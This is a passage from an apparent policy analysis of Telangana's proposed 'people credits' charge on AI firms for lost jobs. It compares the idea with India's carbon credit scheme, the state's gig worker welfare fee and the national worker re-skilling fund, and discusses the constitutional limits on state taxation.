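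They found that after late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to those in the least exposed. Employment of software developers that age fell by nearly a fifth from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline among young workers was mainly in occupations where AI tends to do the task itself, and was much smaller where it helps a person do it.

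The comparison holds the employer constant. If a bank has a bad year, it should cut back on young accountants and young receptionists alike, so a bad year can't easily explain why only the jobs exposed to AI shrank. Excluding technology companies gave similar results. But the data did not identify which employers had adopted AI. The decline also began just as interest rates were rising and companies were undoing their pandemic hiring, and junior programmers may have been unusually vulnerable to both.

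*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. It has a real advantage over the American study because it observed who used AI. But its data ended in 2024, and chatbots that answer questions are a much weaker threat to jobs than the systems of 2026, which can do a day's programming by themselves.

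It is unclear how either result applies to Hyderabad. An American insurer that stops hiring junior programmers in Ohio may be using AI, or it may have opened a GCC in Hyderabad and hired programmers there instead. In the second case, the jobs that appear lost in the payroll records have moved to Telangana. An AI tool that costs the same everywhere also saves an employer much less when it replaces someone on an Indian salary than on an American one.

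Other features of outsourced work make it more exposed. Indian IT companies have traditionally billed for their programmers' time and had a few senior people supervise many juniors. When AI cuts the hours a project needs, the client wants a lower bill and the company needs fewer juniors. NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), a report from the Union government's policy think tank, describes the industry as moving from billable hours towards charging for results. On balance, the American finding about young programmers probably applies to Hyderabad's IT services companies, though the 13% figure does not.

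### Separating AI from everything else

NITI Aayog puts the industry's annual growth at 11 to 13% during the pandemic, 7 to 8% from 2022 to 2024, and only 3 to 5% more recently at the large Indian companies. It lists several causes of the slowdown, including an uncertain economy in the main markets, tariffs, more expensive American work visas and AI, but does not estimate how much each contributed. The United States buys almost 60% of the industry's exports, so Hyderabad can lose jobs when American companies spend cautiously, whether or not anyone in the city uses AI.

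Some of these causes could either add or remove jobs in Hyderabad. More expensive visas make it harder for an Indian company to send engineers to a client in Texas, so the company may lose the contract. They also give the client a reason to open a GCC and have the work done in Hyderabad.

Earlier over-hiring is a simpler explanation. Telangana added about 2.8 lakh technology jobs in the two years to March 2023, an increase of more than 40%. Companies that had hired for a boom would have slowed hiring afterwards even without AI. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) reasonably attributes the cuts in entry-level IT jobs to both automation and over-hiring, but it doesn't show how to divide the cuts between them, which a tax collector would need to know.

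Telangana can also lose potential jobs to other states. Sravan blamed Reddy for the loss of around 20,000 jobs when the IT company Cognizant moved a planned expansion from Hyderabad to Visakhapatnam, 500 kilometres away in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh. Those jobs had never existed in Hyderabad, and if the expansion went ahead, people in Visakhapatnam are now doing the work. This is a loss for Telangana, but not a reason to tax AI companies.

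Job losses are hardest to trace when a company never advertised the jobs, because the only record may be a hiring plan that it does not have to keep or disclose.

Better data could separate some of these causes. If weak demand is causing the job losses, a company's revenue should fall along with its staff. If AI is causing them, the company should be delivering the same work to the same client with fewer people, and the cuts should begin after the team started using AI tools. The cuts should also be larger among testers and junior programmers than among workers who have to visit a site, such as network engineers. Comparing two teams in one company, only one of which had adopted AI, would provide even better evidence.

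If over-hiring rather than AI caused the layoffs, the deepest cuts should be at the companies that grew fastest during the pandemic, whatever AI tools they use now. Telling whether work has disappeared or just moved would require following workers from one employer to the next. India's provident fund, the national retirement scheme for salaried workers, could help because members keep the same account number when they change jobs. But the fund belongs to the Union government, and Telangana would still need employers to report what each person did.

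### How large the losses might be

Technology employment in Telangana stopped growing in 2024-25 while exports kept rising, and large IT companies in India shrank in 2026. AI is plausibly part of the reason, especially for graduates looking for a first job. No one has published a count of Telangana jobs lost to AI, so Reddy was right to ask for one in February.

Any estimate of jobs lost to AI depends heavily on how much employment would have grown without it. If jobs had grown in 2024-25 at the previous year's rate of about 4.5%, the state would have had roughly 50,000 more. If they had kept pace with exports, it would have had over 1.6 lakh more. Weak demand, the end of the boom and a shift to better-paid work could explain most or all of either gap.

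The bigger unknown is what has happened to jobs since March 2025, because AI has improved so much since then. The state's next Socio-Economic Outlook, due with the budget in early 2027, should have a job count for 2025-26. It will probably not give the workers' ages or occupations, and without those it would be difficult to attribute even a large fall to AI.

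## Carbon credits as the model for charging for lost jobs

A government can tax pollution, or it can limit the total and let polluters trade permits. Reddy mixed the two approaches at Harvard when he spoke of taxing AI firms for people credits.

A carbon tax sets the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. If the tax is 1,000 rupees a tonne, a cement plant that can cut its emissions for 600 rupees a tonne will do so, while one that would have to spend 1,500 rupees will pay the tax. The government knows the price in advance but can only guess how far emissions will fall.

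Under a credit scheme, the government decides how much companies must cut and the market sets the price. Suppose the same two plants must each cut 1,000 tonnes. If each makes its own cuts, they spend 6 lakh and 15 lakh rupees, or 21 lakh in all. If the plant with lower costs cuts all 2,000 tonnes, it spends 12 lakh and can sell the other plant 1,000 credits at, say, 1,000 rupees each. Emissions fall by the same amount for 12 lakh, and both companies save money. This is the usual argument for trading, and Mondaq gives it for India's scheme.

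Taxes and credits also differ in who gets the money. A tax goes to the government, whereas in the trade above one cement company paid 10 lakh rupees to another. Some governments raise money by auctioning credits, but India plans to give them free to plants that beat their targets. Reddy wants money for people who have lost their jobs, so a tax would suit his purpose better than the credits he took as his model.

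### India's carbon scheme, step by step

Parliament amended the Energy Conservation Act in 2022 to allow a carbon market, and the Union government issued the Carbon Credit Trading Scheme under the act in June 2023. The environment ministry can set binding targets for individual plants under a separate law, the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986, according to the Bureau of Energy Efficiency's *Detailed Procedure for Compliance Mechanism under CCTS* (2024). The bureau, a Union agency, administers the scheme.

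The government intends to cover about 750 plants in nine industries, including steel, cement, aluminium, oil refining and textiles, but not coal-fired power stations, although thermal power accounts for roughly 40% of the country's emissions. By January 2026 the environment ministry had set targets for about 490 plants, according to *Compliance obligations under India's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme enter into force* by ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets. But Business Standard's *The hazy road to Antalya* (2026), based on a check of the official notices in November, reports that only about 295 plants had a target for 2025-26, the scheme's first year. Refineries and textile mills were no longer included for that year, probably because the ministry amended its January notice in September.

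A plant's target is set in tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit of output, such as a tonne of cement. Officials start from the plant's verified figure for 2023-24, then consider the available technology, its cost and how far the plant lags behind the cleanest plant in its industry.

To measure its emissions, the plant multiplies the fuel it burns by standard figures for the carbon in each fuel. It adds the gases from its chemical processes and the emissions from generating the electricity it buys. An accredited agency checks the result. The first verified reports were due on 31 July 2026.

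The bureau then applies a formula:

certificates earned = (target intensity − actual intensity) × output

Intensity here means emissions per unit of output, and each certificate stands for one tonne. If the result is negative, the plant must cover the shortfall with certificates it buys or has saved from earlier years.

Climate Fact Checks' *India Carbon Market Explained* gives the example of a cement plant that emitted 0.72 tonnes per tonne of cement in the baseline year. Its target is 0.70, and it reaches 0.69 while expanding production from 1 million tonnes to 1.15 million. Under the formula, it earns 0.01 × 1,150,000, or 11,500 certificates. The bureau's director, Saurabh Diddi, has said that officials set the targets with a carbon cost of around 10 dollars a tonne in mind. At that price, the plant could sell its certificates for 115,000 dollars, a little over 1 crore rupees, even though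 its total emissions have risen by about 10%, from 720,000 tonnes to 793,500.

The European Union caps total emissions and lowers the cap every year. India has no such cap, although UNFCCC's *Carbon Pricing Instruments* (2026), a presentation on India's progress, uses the term "cap-and-trade". India wants its cement and steel industries to grow, so it asks them to pollute less per tonne of product. A company that increases production can therefore meet its target every year while polluting more in total.

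If a plant misses its target and does not cover the shortfall, the Central Pollution Control Board charges it twice the average trading price of certificates, Corporate Professionals (2025) explains. The company can present its case first and has 90 days to pay. The money goes into a separate account for the scheme's own purposes, according to IndiaLaw, so even the penalties do not compensate the people who live beside the plant.

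As of late 2026, the certificates had no market price because trading had not started. The power minister promised in March that it would start within four months, and officials later gave October as the expected start. On 19 October the bureau was still asking for comments on a draft trading procedure, and the electricity regulator has to approve the final version, according to Makhana Mornings' *India's draft carbon-credit procedure draws a line on resale* (2026). Diddi had said early in the year that most sectors would be trading by the end of 2027. The penalty is based on the average price of traded certificates, so it can't be calculated until trading begins.

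The delay matters for Telangana because a carbon market should be easier to set up than a charge for lost jobs. The bureau had already regulated the energy efficiency of many of the same plants for a decade, yet nearly four years after Parliament changed the law, it still had no working carbon market. Reddy has about two years left in his term, and nobody has yet measured job losses from AI in his state.

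### A worked example of people credits

Reddy has given no figures, so this example is invented. Suppose Telangana sets a target of one job per crore rupees of revenue. A company with 800 staff and revenue of 1,000 crore rupees has an actual intensity of 0.8 jobs per crore. The same formula gives (1 − 0.8) × 1,000, or 200. With carbon, a positive result means the plant has earned certificates, but here it means the company is 200 jobs short and owes 200 people credits. At 2 lakh rupees each, it pays 4 crore rupees.

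If the company used to have 1,000 staff and replaced 200 of them with AI, charging it 4 crore is roughly what Reddy seems to want. But it would pay the same 4 crore if it had always had 800 staff and had increased its revenue from 800 crore to 1,000 crore, although nobody had lost a job. In that case, AI may have done the work of 200 people the company would otherwise have hired, which would count as displacement, or the company may have found clients who pay better.

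Inflation alone would raise the bill. If the company's prices rose 5% and nothing else changed, its revenue would reach 1,050 crore rupees and it would owe another 50 credits, or 1 crore rupees. Cement plants do not have this problem because officials measure their output in tonnes.

A company could also cut jobs and still sell credits, just as a cement plant can pollute more and still sell them. If its revenue fell from 1,000 crore rupees to 700 crore, it would need only 700 employees to meet the target. It could then cut its staff from 1,000 to 800 and sell 100 credits for 2 crore rupees.

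The obvious alternative is to fix the baseline at past headcount and charge the company for every job below it. Here is what four invented companies would pay at 2 lakh rupees a credit:

| What happened | Target of one job per crore of revenue | Baseline fixed at past headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue stays at 1,000 crore, staff fall from 1,000 to 800 | 4 crore | 4 crore |
| Revenue grows from 800 to 1,000 crore, staff stay at 800 | 4 crore | Nothing |
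| Revenue falls from 1,000 to 800 crore, staff fall from 1,000 to 800 | Nothing | 4 crore |
| New company with revenue of 1,000 crore and 50 staff | 19 crore | Nothing |

Under a headcount baseline, the growing company would pay nothing, but a company that cut jobs after losing a fifth of its business would pay, even if the loss had nothing to do with AI. A start-up that uses AI to do with 50 people what its rivals do with 1,000 would also pay nothing. Neither method tests whether AI replaced workers.

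The choice of baseline would matter in Telangana. If the state had required its technology industry to maintain the 2023-24 ratio of jobs to exports, the industry as a whole would have been about 1.66 lakh jobs short a year later and owed about 3,300 crore rupees at 2 lakh rupees a credit. If the baseline had been the previous year's headcount, the industry would have owed 140 crore rupees, because the official count fell by 7,000 jobs. In either case, too few companies would have had spare credits to sell to the rest.

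GCCs would mostly escape a target based on revenue, because their revenue follows their payroll. A GCC that cut a fifth of its staff would lose nearly a fifth of its revenue, so its jobs per crore of revenue would hardly change. Under a headcount baseline, it would be charged for those cuts.

But the state would have to pick a baseline year. If it chose March 2023, a company that hired heavily in the pandemic boom would have a high baseline, while one that had already cut staff would have a low one. India's carbon scheme has the same flaw. Business Standard's *India's carbon credit market needs liquidity and credible price signals* (2026) criticizes the softer targets given to plants with high past emissions as unfair to cleaner rivals. If Telangana announced a future baseline year, companies would have a reason to cut jobs before it arrived.

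A better measure would compare the number of workers with the amount of work done. If twelve people at an insurer's GCC check 12,000 claims a year, the state could set a target of one checker per 1,000 claims, and the GCC would owe two credits if ten people did the same work. Officials set targets for cement in a similar way. This would suit routine work, but the state would need a separate benchmark for every kind of job, and the unit of output would be hard to define for a team that designs software.

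### Where jobs differ from carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one plant's cut can make up for another plant's emissions. Hiring at one company does not make up for job losses at another in the same way. If an insurer cuts two claims checkers and a hotel hires two receptionists, the credits balance, but the claims checkers are still out of work.

Jobs also differ in value. With one credit per job, a company could dismiss an engineer on 40 lakh rupees a year, hire two trainees on 4 lakh each, and end up with an extra credit and a smaller wage bill. The carbon scheme covers more than one gas, but officials can convert the others into their carbon dioxide equivalent using published figures for how much each warms the planet. No such figures exist for jobs. The state could weight credits by salary, but that would protect the best-paid workers most.

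India's carbon scheme charges the plant that burns the coal, not the mine that sold it. A plant must also count the emissions from generating the electricity it buys, even though they occur elsewhere. By the same rule, the insurer's GCC would owe people credits for its claims checkers, and the AI developer in San Francisco would owe nothing. That is nearly the opposite of what Reddy's remark about companies worth trillions of dollars suggests.

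A government can tax coal at the mine because a tonne of a given coal releases about the same amount of carbon whoever burns it. An AI developer has no comparable figure for the jobs its model will displace, because one customer may use the model to replace claims checkers and another may use it to help them work faster.

Work can also leave the state. Some countries that price carbon also charge imports, to discourage factories from moving abroad. Britain's border charge starts in January 2027, and importers will be able to seek relief for the carbon price that Indian producers have already paid, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UK Adds India's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme To Qualifying Carbon Pricing List* (2026). Telangana has no equivalent charge on software written in Bengaluru. If a company moved 200 jobs there, it would owe Telangana 4 crore rupees under a headcount baseline, even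 though automation had eliminated none of them.

The Indian state of Gujarat announced in May 2022 that it would set up its own carbon market for large industrial plants and power stations, according to ICAP's *Indian Carbon Credit Trading Scheme*. However, a power station is much harder to relocate than an office of programmers.

### Is a lost job a harm like pollution?

The usual economic case for taxing pollution is that polluters impose costs on other people. Suppose a factory saves 1 lakh rupees by not fitting a filter, and its neighbours spend 3 lakh on lung treatment as a result. Society is 2 lakh worse off. A tax equal to the damage would make the factory fit the filter.

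Suppose an insurer pays a claims checker 6 lakh rupees a year and finds that AI can do her work for 1 lakh. She loses her job and eventually finds another that pays 4 lakh. She is 2 lakh a year worse off, but the insurer is 5 lakh better off, and the claims still get checked. Her loss is a shift of income through the market, which economists call a pecuniary externality. In a well-functioning market, such a loss is no reason to think the insurer should have kept her on.

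The objection has some force in Hyderabad, whose technology industry grew by doing work more cheaply than Americans could. If every worker who lost out to a cheaper method could claim compensation from whoever supplied it, American programmers could claim it from Tata Consultancy Services.

However, the example leaves out the time between the two jobs. If the checker spends a year retraining, she needs money to live on that year, and a bank may not lend it to her against her future salary. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models this problem. In the model, displaced workers take time to move to other occupations and cannot borrow enough to get by in the meantime. Companies decide how fast to automate based on their own profits, and ignore that they are lowering workers' incomes when those workers need money most. They therefore automate faster than is efficient, even if the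 government places no value on equality.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to American data and calculated the best tax on investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It slows automation, which takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.8% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.2%.

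Beraja and Zorzi's model is the best economic argument for something like Reddy's tax, but it does not support people credits in particular. The tax in the model is temporary and falls on investment, so nobody has to count lost jobs. It also works by slowing automation, whereas Reddy talked about compensation. In the model, a government that could pay displaced workers enough to tide them over would have no reason to tax automation. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments can afford this, because matching the benefit of their tax would take about $20,000 for the average displaced American worker.

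The percentages would not carry over to Telangana, where wages, savings and access to credit differ. The mechanism might well be stronger there, since India has little money for retraining or a safety net, as Barua (2026), an independent economist in India, points out in *The Case For a Robot Tax*. Barua wants to discourage what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" innovation, which replaces workers without making the economy much more productive. Low Indian wages should discourage it already, but Barua warns that AI companies may sell below cost to win the market. In that case the insurer's saving would partly be a temporary subsidy from the developer, and the checker could lose her job to a system that really costs more than she does.

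Asriyan (2026) has a less encouraging result for the young workers Reddy worries about. Automating junior work lowers pay early in a career and raises it later. Fewer people then choose careers that depend on experience, and workers can end up worse off. But the change is still efficient in the economists' sense that nobody can be made better off without hurting someone else. Senior workers, for example, get the higher wages without having gone through the badly paid junior years, and they would lose if the government prevented the change.

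Reddy himself argued from fairness, which does not depend on any of this. Even if replacing the claims checker makes society richer, one can think the insurer should share its 5 lakh rupees with her. Beraja and Zorzi note that most earlier economic arguments for taxing automation were of this kind, with automation treated as efficient and some loss of output accepted in return for a more equal distribution.

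But fairness is a better argument for taxing the gains from AI than for charging by the job. A developer may profit greatly from a model that displaces few people in Telangana, while an IT company may cut hundreds of jobs to survive, yet the IT company would pay more under people credits. It is also hard to see why only people who lose jobs to AI should get help, when a checker who loses her job because her employer lost a client has the same rent to pay.

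## Two Indian levies that already fund workers' welfare

India already has two levies that resemble parts of Reddy's idea. Telangana charges ride and delivery apps a small fee on what they pay their workers, and a national law makes employers pay 15 days' wages into a fund for each worker they dismiss. Both take money from companies and spend it on workers, as people credits would have to, but neither taxes AI.

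### The fee on gig work

Delivery riders, cab drivers and other gig workers find jobs through an app but are not employees of the company that runs it, so most have no insurance or pension from an employer. On 30 March 2026, three days after the Harvard speech, the Assembly passed a law to fund their welfare. The governor signed it on 25 April, and the state published it on 28 April as Act 21 of 2026.

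The final text, Telangana Gazette's *The Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration, Social Security and Welfare) Act* (2026), applies to aggregators, the companies whose apps connect customers with workers or sellers. The services it covers include ride sharing, food delivery, logistics, online marketplaces, healthcare and travel. Any aggregator that serves Telangana, even from another state or overseas, must register and submit its list of workers within 45 days of the Act taking effect. The state then registers those workers automatically.

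The aggregator pays a fee on each payout, the net amount it pays a worker for a job. The April 2025 draft set the fee at 1 to 2% of the payout, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Telangana Gig and Platform Workers (Registration, Social Security, and Welfare)*, a brief from a Delhi group that analyses bills. South First's *Telangana Assembly passes comprehensive Gig Workers Welfare Bill* (2026) gave the same range for the bill the Assembly passed. The government sets the rate by notification and can vary it by service.

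Suppose a customer pays 400 rupees for dinner and its delivery, and the app pays the rider 60. At 1% of the rider's pay, the fee is 0.60 rupees, and at 2% it is 1.20, whatever the dinner costs. If the rider makes 400 such deliveries in a month, he earns 24,000 rupees and the app owes 240 or 480 rupees, which it deposits at the end of the month.

The fee is easy to check because the app has to report every payout to a government system as it happens. Vision IAS's *Telangana Assembly passes Gig Workers Bill* (2026), a summary for civil service candidates, mentions returns every three months, but the published Act requires an annual return and a quarterly update on the number of workers.

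An aggregator that pays late owes interest. It also faces a fine of 50,000 rupees the first time, 1 lakh the second time and 1.5 lakh the third. After that, each fine is five times the fee due. For an app that owes 50 lakh rupees a month, the first three fines add up to only 3 lakh, but the fourth is 2.5 crore. The 2025 draft included a prison term of up to a year. PRS Legislative Research questioned whether failing to pay should be a crime, and the final Act punishes it only with fines.

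The state would recover an unpaid fee through the criminal procedure for collecting fines, which relies on seizing money or property. That should work against a ride company with an office and bank accounts in Hyderabad. It would be much less effective against an AI developer in San Francisco with no office or accounts there, even if a people credits law covered overseas companies as clearly as this one does.

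### Who really pays

The Act bars aggregators from deducting the fee from workers' pay, although section 15 seems to protect only pay under terms that predate the Act. The rules that followed in November are broader. The journalist L. Venkat Ram Reddy (2026) wrote in *Telangana Gig Workers Welfare Fund May Mobilise up to Rs 206 Cr* that aggregators must bear the whole fee.

Even so, an app could offer workers 59 rupees per delivery next year instead of 60, or add a rupee to the customer's bill. The government can set standard rates of pay under the Act, which might prevent the pay cut, but nothing in the Act stops an app from charging customers more. When the state was discussing the draft, Telangana Today's *Telangana to levy 1–2 per cent cess on gig services* (2025) described the charge as one consumers would bear.

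An AI developer could pass on a tax in the same way. Its customers in Telangana include small businesses that have not displaced any workers, and they might pay part of a tax that Reddy intended for companies worth trillions of dollars.

### The board and the fund

A board chaired by the labour minister runs the scheme. The government appoints four members to represent workers, four to represent aggregators and two from civil society. Officials from several departments, including information technology, finance and commercial taxes, also have seats.

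The fee goes into a separate fund for registered gig workers. The board may spend no more than 5% of each year's receipts on administration, and the state's Accountant General audits the accounts. Reddy could copy this arrangement for displaced workers, which would make it harder for a later government to spend the money on other things, such as roads.

It would still leave open what the workers get. PRS Legislative Research criticised the draft for not specifying benefits, and the final Act leaves them to schemes the government announces later. A worker may also have to complete a minimum number of jobs in a quarter to qualify, though this condition does not apply if the worker dies on the job. The test is reasonable for gig workers, but a similar one based on past work would exclude graduates who never got a first job.

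### Seven months from vote to rules

The government issued a notification about implementing the Act on 1 June, according to *Notification regarding implementation of Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers* (2026), a notice from the compliance company Simpliance. But two months later, Deccan Chronicle's *State Govt Finalises Guidelines For Gig Workers Welfare Act* (2026) reported that the Act was still not in force because it had no operating guidelines.

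By then, gig workers' unions had held a 12-hour strike that disrupted rides and food deliveries across the state and announced an indefinite one from 8 August. Reddy told officials to have the law working by 15 August, but the rules did not come into force until 14 November.

The strikes probably helped, but people displaced by AI would find it hard to do the same. Delivery riders can halt a city's food deliveries by refusing to work. Programmers who have lost their jobs have no work to refuse, and graduates who were never hired have no colleagues to organise.

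Rahul Gandhi, the Congress leader of the opposition in the national parliament, launched the welfare scheme in Hyderabad the day the rules took effect. It provides accident insurance of 5 lakh rupees, health cover of 10 lakh rupees and rest areas with Wi-Fi, according to The New Indian Express' *Rahul Gandhi launches Telangana gig workers’ welfare scheme* (2026). In March, South First had reported that the fund would also pay for pensions and maternity benefits.

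At the launch, Reddy said the state had already set up the board and was providing insurance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Reddy Fulfils Rahul Gandhi’s Promise to Secure Gig Workers* (2026). Some of that insurance may not be new, because Telangana's existing hospital scheme for poorer families, Rajiv Aarogyasri, also covers up to 10 lakh rupees.

The rate the aggregators are paying is unclear. IANS's *Rahul Gandhi launches Telangana Gig Workers' Welfare scheme* (2026) reported that Gandhi spoke of 1% of every ride or delivery. But Venkat Ram Reddy described a fee of up to 2% of each payout, and three days after the launch he reported official forecasts of 103 crore rupees a year at 1% and 206 crore at 2%. The government may not have settled on a rate, or it may be leaving room for an increase.

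These are forecasts, not money collected. By early December there had been time for one monthly deposit at most.

At 1%, the levy is forecast to raise about 1,700 rupees a year for each of the state's nearly six lakh gig workers. That should pay for accident insurance, but it would hardly buy a 10 lakh health policy on the open market. The state will probably have to add its own money, which the Act allows. People credits could face a larger shortfall, since a displaced worker may need months of income and not just an insurance premium.

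Telangana took 19 months to get from a published draft of its gig workers' bill to working rules. At that pace, a people credits bill drafted this month would have rules in the middle of 2028, shortly before the next state election. Reddy's bill could take longer, because the idea is less familiar and he has no draft yet. It is mildly encouraging for him that the governor, a Union appointee, signed the gig workers' bill in less than four weeks, though the Union government had less reason to object to a bill that resembled its own law.

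### Other states and the national code

Parliament passed the national law, the Code on Social Security, in 2020. It took effect on 21 November 2025, but workers' benefits still depend on schemes the government must announce, according to Business Standard's *Telangana gig workers' law goes beyond Centre's social security framework* (2026).

Section 114 of the code provides for aggregators to contribute between 1 and 2% of their annual turnover, capped at 5% of what they pay gig workers. Telangana counts its own fee towards this contribution so companies do not pay twice, and can make rules for cases where the two amounts differ.

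The two levies could differ a lot. At 1% of turnover, a shopping app with a turnover of 100 crore rupees in Telangana would owe 1 crore under the national code, but if it pays its delivery workers 10 crore, the limit reduces that to 50 lakh. Telangana's fee at 1% would be only 10 lakh. A ride app with the same turnover that paid its drivers 60 crore would owe 1 crore under the national code and 60 lakh under the state's. The state's fee rises with the number of people an app pays, while the national contribution depends partly on how much it sells.

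Rajasthan passed the first state law of this kind in 2023, with a fee based on the value of each transaction. The Congress government that passed it lost power that December, and the new BJP government was slow to write the rules. Telangana's scheme, by contrast, has its rules in place well before the next election.

Neighbouring Karnataka has got further than Rajasthan. Its bill allowed a fee of 1 to 5% of each payout, depending on the type of aggregator, according to PRS Legislative Research. In February 2026 the state announced its rates and made the fee compulsory, South First's *Karnataka notifies welfare fee on gig platforms* (2026) reported. Vision IAS says Jharkhand and Bihar have passed similar bills.

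Telangana therefore risks little by charging delivery apps. They also pay a fee in Bengaluru, and they need riders in Hyderabad to deliver food there. A GCC can write software for a New York bank from either Hyderabad or Bengaluru, so the gig fee is poor evidence that a state could safely charge GCCs for lost jobs. The fee is better evidence for a charge on AI services sold to customers in Telangana.

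### If nobody is driving

Suppose a ride company pays drivers in Hyderabad 100 crore rupees a year and owes a fee of 1 crore. It then replaces half of them with self-driving cars. Its payouts fall to 50 crore and its fee to 50 lakh, just when thousands of drivers need help. If it replaced all of them, it would owe no fee, and its national contribution would also fall to zero because that contribution is capped according to what the company pays gig workers.

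The fee even gives the company a reason to replace drivers with machines, since it adds 1 or 2% to the cost of a human driver and nothing to the cost of a machine. This incentive is slight while the rate is so low, but if a state raised the rate to support displaced drivers, the companies that still employed people would pay the increase.

A fee on fares could avoid this, because passengers would still pay fares in driverless cars. But the law would have to apply to every ride, not only rides that involve a gig worker.

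AI companies might already owe the gig fee. Many AI developers rely on freelancers, often hired through an online platform, to label images or grade a model's answers. If such a platform pays people in Hyderabad and falls under one of the Act's broad categories, it would owe a fee on their pay, whether or not the finished model displaced anyone.

For people credits, the gig fee is useful mainly as a model for collection. The app records each payout and who received it, so the state can check the amount with simple arithmetic. An AI developer keeps similar records of its sales, but it has no record of the workers its customers decided not to hire, such as claims checkers.

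### Fifteen days' wages for a dismissal

India's Industrial Relations Code comes closer to a charge per lost job. Section 83 provides for a worker re-skilling fund, into which employers pay 15 days of each retrenched worker's last wages. In Indian law, retrenchment means dismissal for almost any reason other than misconduct.

The fund is supposed to pay the same amount into her bank account within 45 days. Despite the fund's name, section 83 does not require her to spend the money on training. In practice, the money works like a small extra severance payment that passes through the government.

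The claims checker earns 6 lakh rupees a year, or 50,000 a month, and AI could replace her for 1 lakh. If all her pay counts as wages, the employer would owe the fund 25,000 rupees. That is 5% of the 5 lakh it would save in the first year, too little to deter it from replacing her. If she spent a year retraining, the money would cover two weeks of her old pay.

It could be even less, because the code's definition of wages excludes some allowances. An employer that pays half of her salary in such allowances would owe only 12,500 rupees.

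The employer must also give her a month's notice, or a month's wages instead, and pay her compensation of 15 days' pay for each year she has worked. After four years the compensation comes to about 1 lakh rupees, four times the contribution to the fund. These requirements are much older than the fund. Because compensation rises with length of service, the newest employees are the cheapest to dismiss, and Reddy expects AI to affect them most.

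The contribution is the same whether the employer replaced the checker with AI, lost a client or hired too many people in the boom, so nobody has to prove that AI was the cause. That removes the hardest problem with people credits, but a hotel that uses no AI pays on the same terms as a software company, which is quite different from what Reddy proposed at Harvard.

### Are programmers covered?

Many of these employees probably count as workers under the code, which defines a worker as someone employed to do manual, skilled, technical, operational or clerical work, among other kinds, with no upper limit on pay. A tester or programmer who spends the day testing or programming fits this definition, as does a claims checker.

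The code excludes people who mainly do managerial or administrative work, and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month. Nearly all supervisors in Hyderabad's technology offices would earn more than that. Indian courts usually look at what people do, not at their job titles, so a "team leader" who mostly writes code might still qualify. The employer may well disagree, and the worker would then have to decide whether to pursue a legal dispute over 25,000 rupees.

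This exclusion could cover many of the 12,000 workers whose jobs TCS said it would cut in 2025. Most were middle and senior staff, many of whom presumably managed other people. TCS would have owed the fund nothing for those who did, even after the code took effect.

Employers can also reduce their headcount without retrenching anyone. A company owes nothing if a programmer resigns and it does not replace her, if her fixed-term contract runs out, or if her manager persuades her to resign in return for a good reference and two months' pay.

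Few companies would go to much trouble to avoid a charge of 25,000 rupees per dismissed worker. If the charge were 2 lakh rupees, as in the earlier examples of people credits, some probably would, for instance by hiring more people on one-year contracts. A large enough charge could therefore make jobs less secure for the people it was meant to protect.

The fund would not raise much either. Telangana's official count of technology jobs fell by 7,000 in 2024-25. If all of those losses had been retrenchments, and employers had contributed an average of 25,000 rupees for each, they would have paid 17.5 crore rupees. The real figure would have been much lower, because many of the workers must have resigned. Employers would also have paid nothing for the jobs they decided not to create.

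### A fund that may exist only on paper

The Industrial Relations Code took effect on 21 November 2025 along with India's three other new labour codes. According to a June 2026 notice from Simpliance, the rules for applying the codes were still missing. In the meantime, the old rules continue to apply where they are consistent with the codes, but they offer little help with the re-skilling fund because the laws that the codes replaced had no such fund.

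For most private companies in Hyderabad, the state government is responsible for setting up the fund and deciding how the money reaches workers. Reddy could do this without a new law or a definition of an AI firm. With a working fund, the state would also have a list of retrenched workers and their employers, but not the reasons the workers lost their jobs. The list is part of the information he asked the Union government for in February.

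He cannot raise the contribution on his own, since only the Union government can change the number of days' wages. But section 83 lets a state add money from other sources, so Telangana could top up the payments from its own budget or invite AI companies to contribute. The power to name other sources for a fund is weak legal authority for a compulsory charge on an AI developer that has not dismissed anyone.

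## Which taxes an Indian state may impose on AI companies

The Union, not the states, has the power to impose most taxes that would reach an AI developer. Telangana's best option is probably a welfare fee on employers. No court has ruled on a charge for jobs lost to AI, so any view on whether people credits would be legal is a prediction based on the Constitution's wording and rulings on other subjects.

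### The three lists

Article 246 of India's Constitution divides lawmaking between Parliament and the state legislatures through three lists (Union law ministry, Legislative Department, 2025). Only Parliament can legislate on the Union List, which includes banking and railways. The State List, which includes police and land, belongs to the states. Both can legislate on the Concurrent List, which includes employment and social security.

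The lists in the Government of India's *Seventh Schedule* (2023) separate taxes from other subjects. In the State List, entries 1 to 45 are general subjects and entries 46 to 63 are mostly taxes. In a judgment about mining, the Supreme Court of India (2024) confirmed that a government cannot derive a power to tax from a general entry. For example, Parliament's power over railways does not include taxing rail fares, which have their own entry. By the same reasoning, Telangana's power to make laws about employment does not let it tax companies for cutting jobs.

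None of the lists has an entry for a tax on lost jobs. Article 248 and entry 97 of the Union List give Parliament the power to impose any tax that the other two lists leave out, so the fact that people credits are a new kind of tax weakens the state's case for imposing them.

The mining judgment is more encouraging for a state whose tax falls under an entry in the State List. The judges held by eight to one that states could tax mining even though Parliament regulates it, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Nature of royalty paid by mine leaseholders*. They warned that weakening the states' taxing powers would leave less money for welfare. If Telangana could fit its tax under such an entry, the Union's wish to attract AI companies would probably not be enough to defeat it in court.

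### Profits and valuations

Only Parliament can tax company profits, under entries 82 and 85 of the Union List. Under entry 86, only Parliament can tax companies' capital and the value of their assets. If Reddy wanted to tax companies according to their "trillions of dollars of valuation", Parliament would have to enact that tax too.

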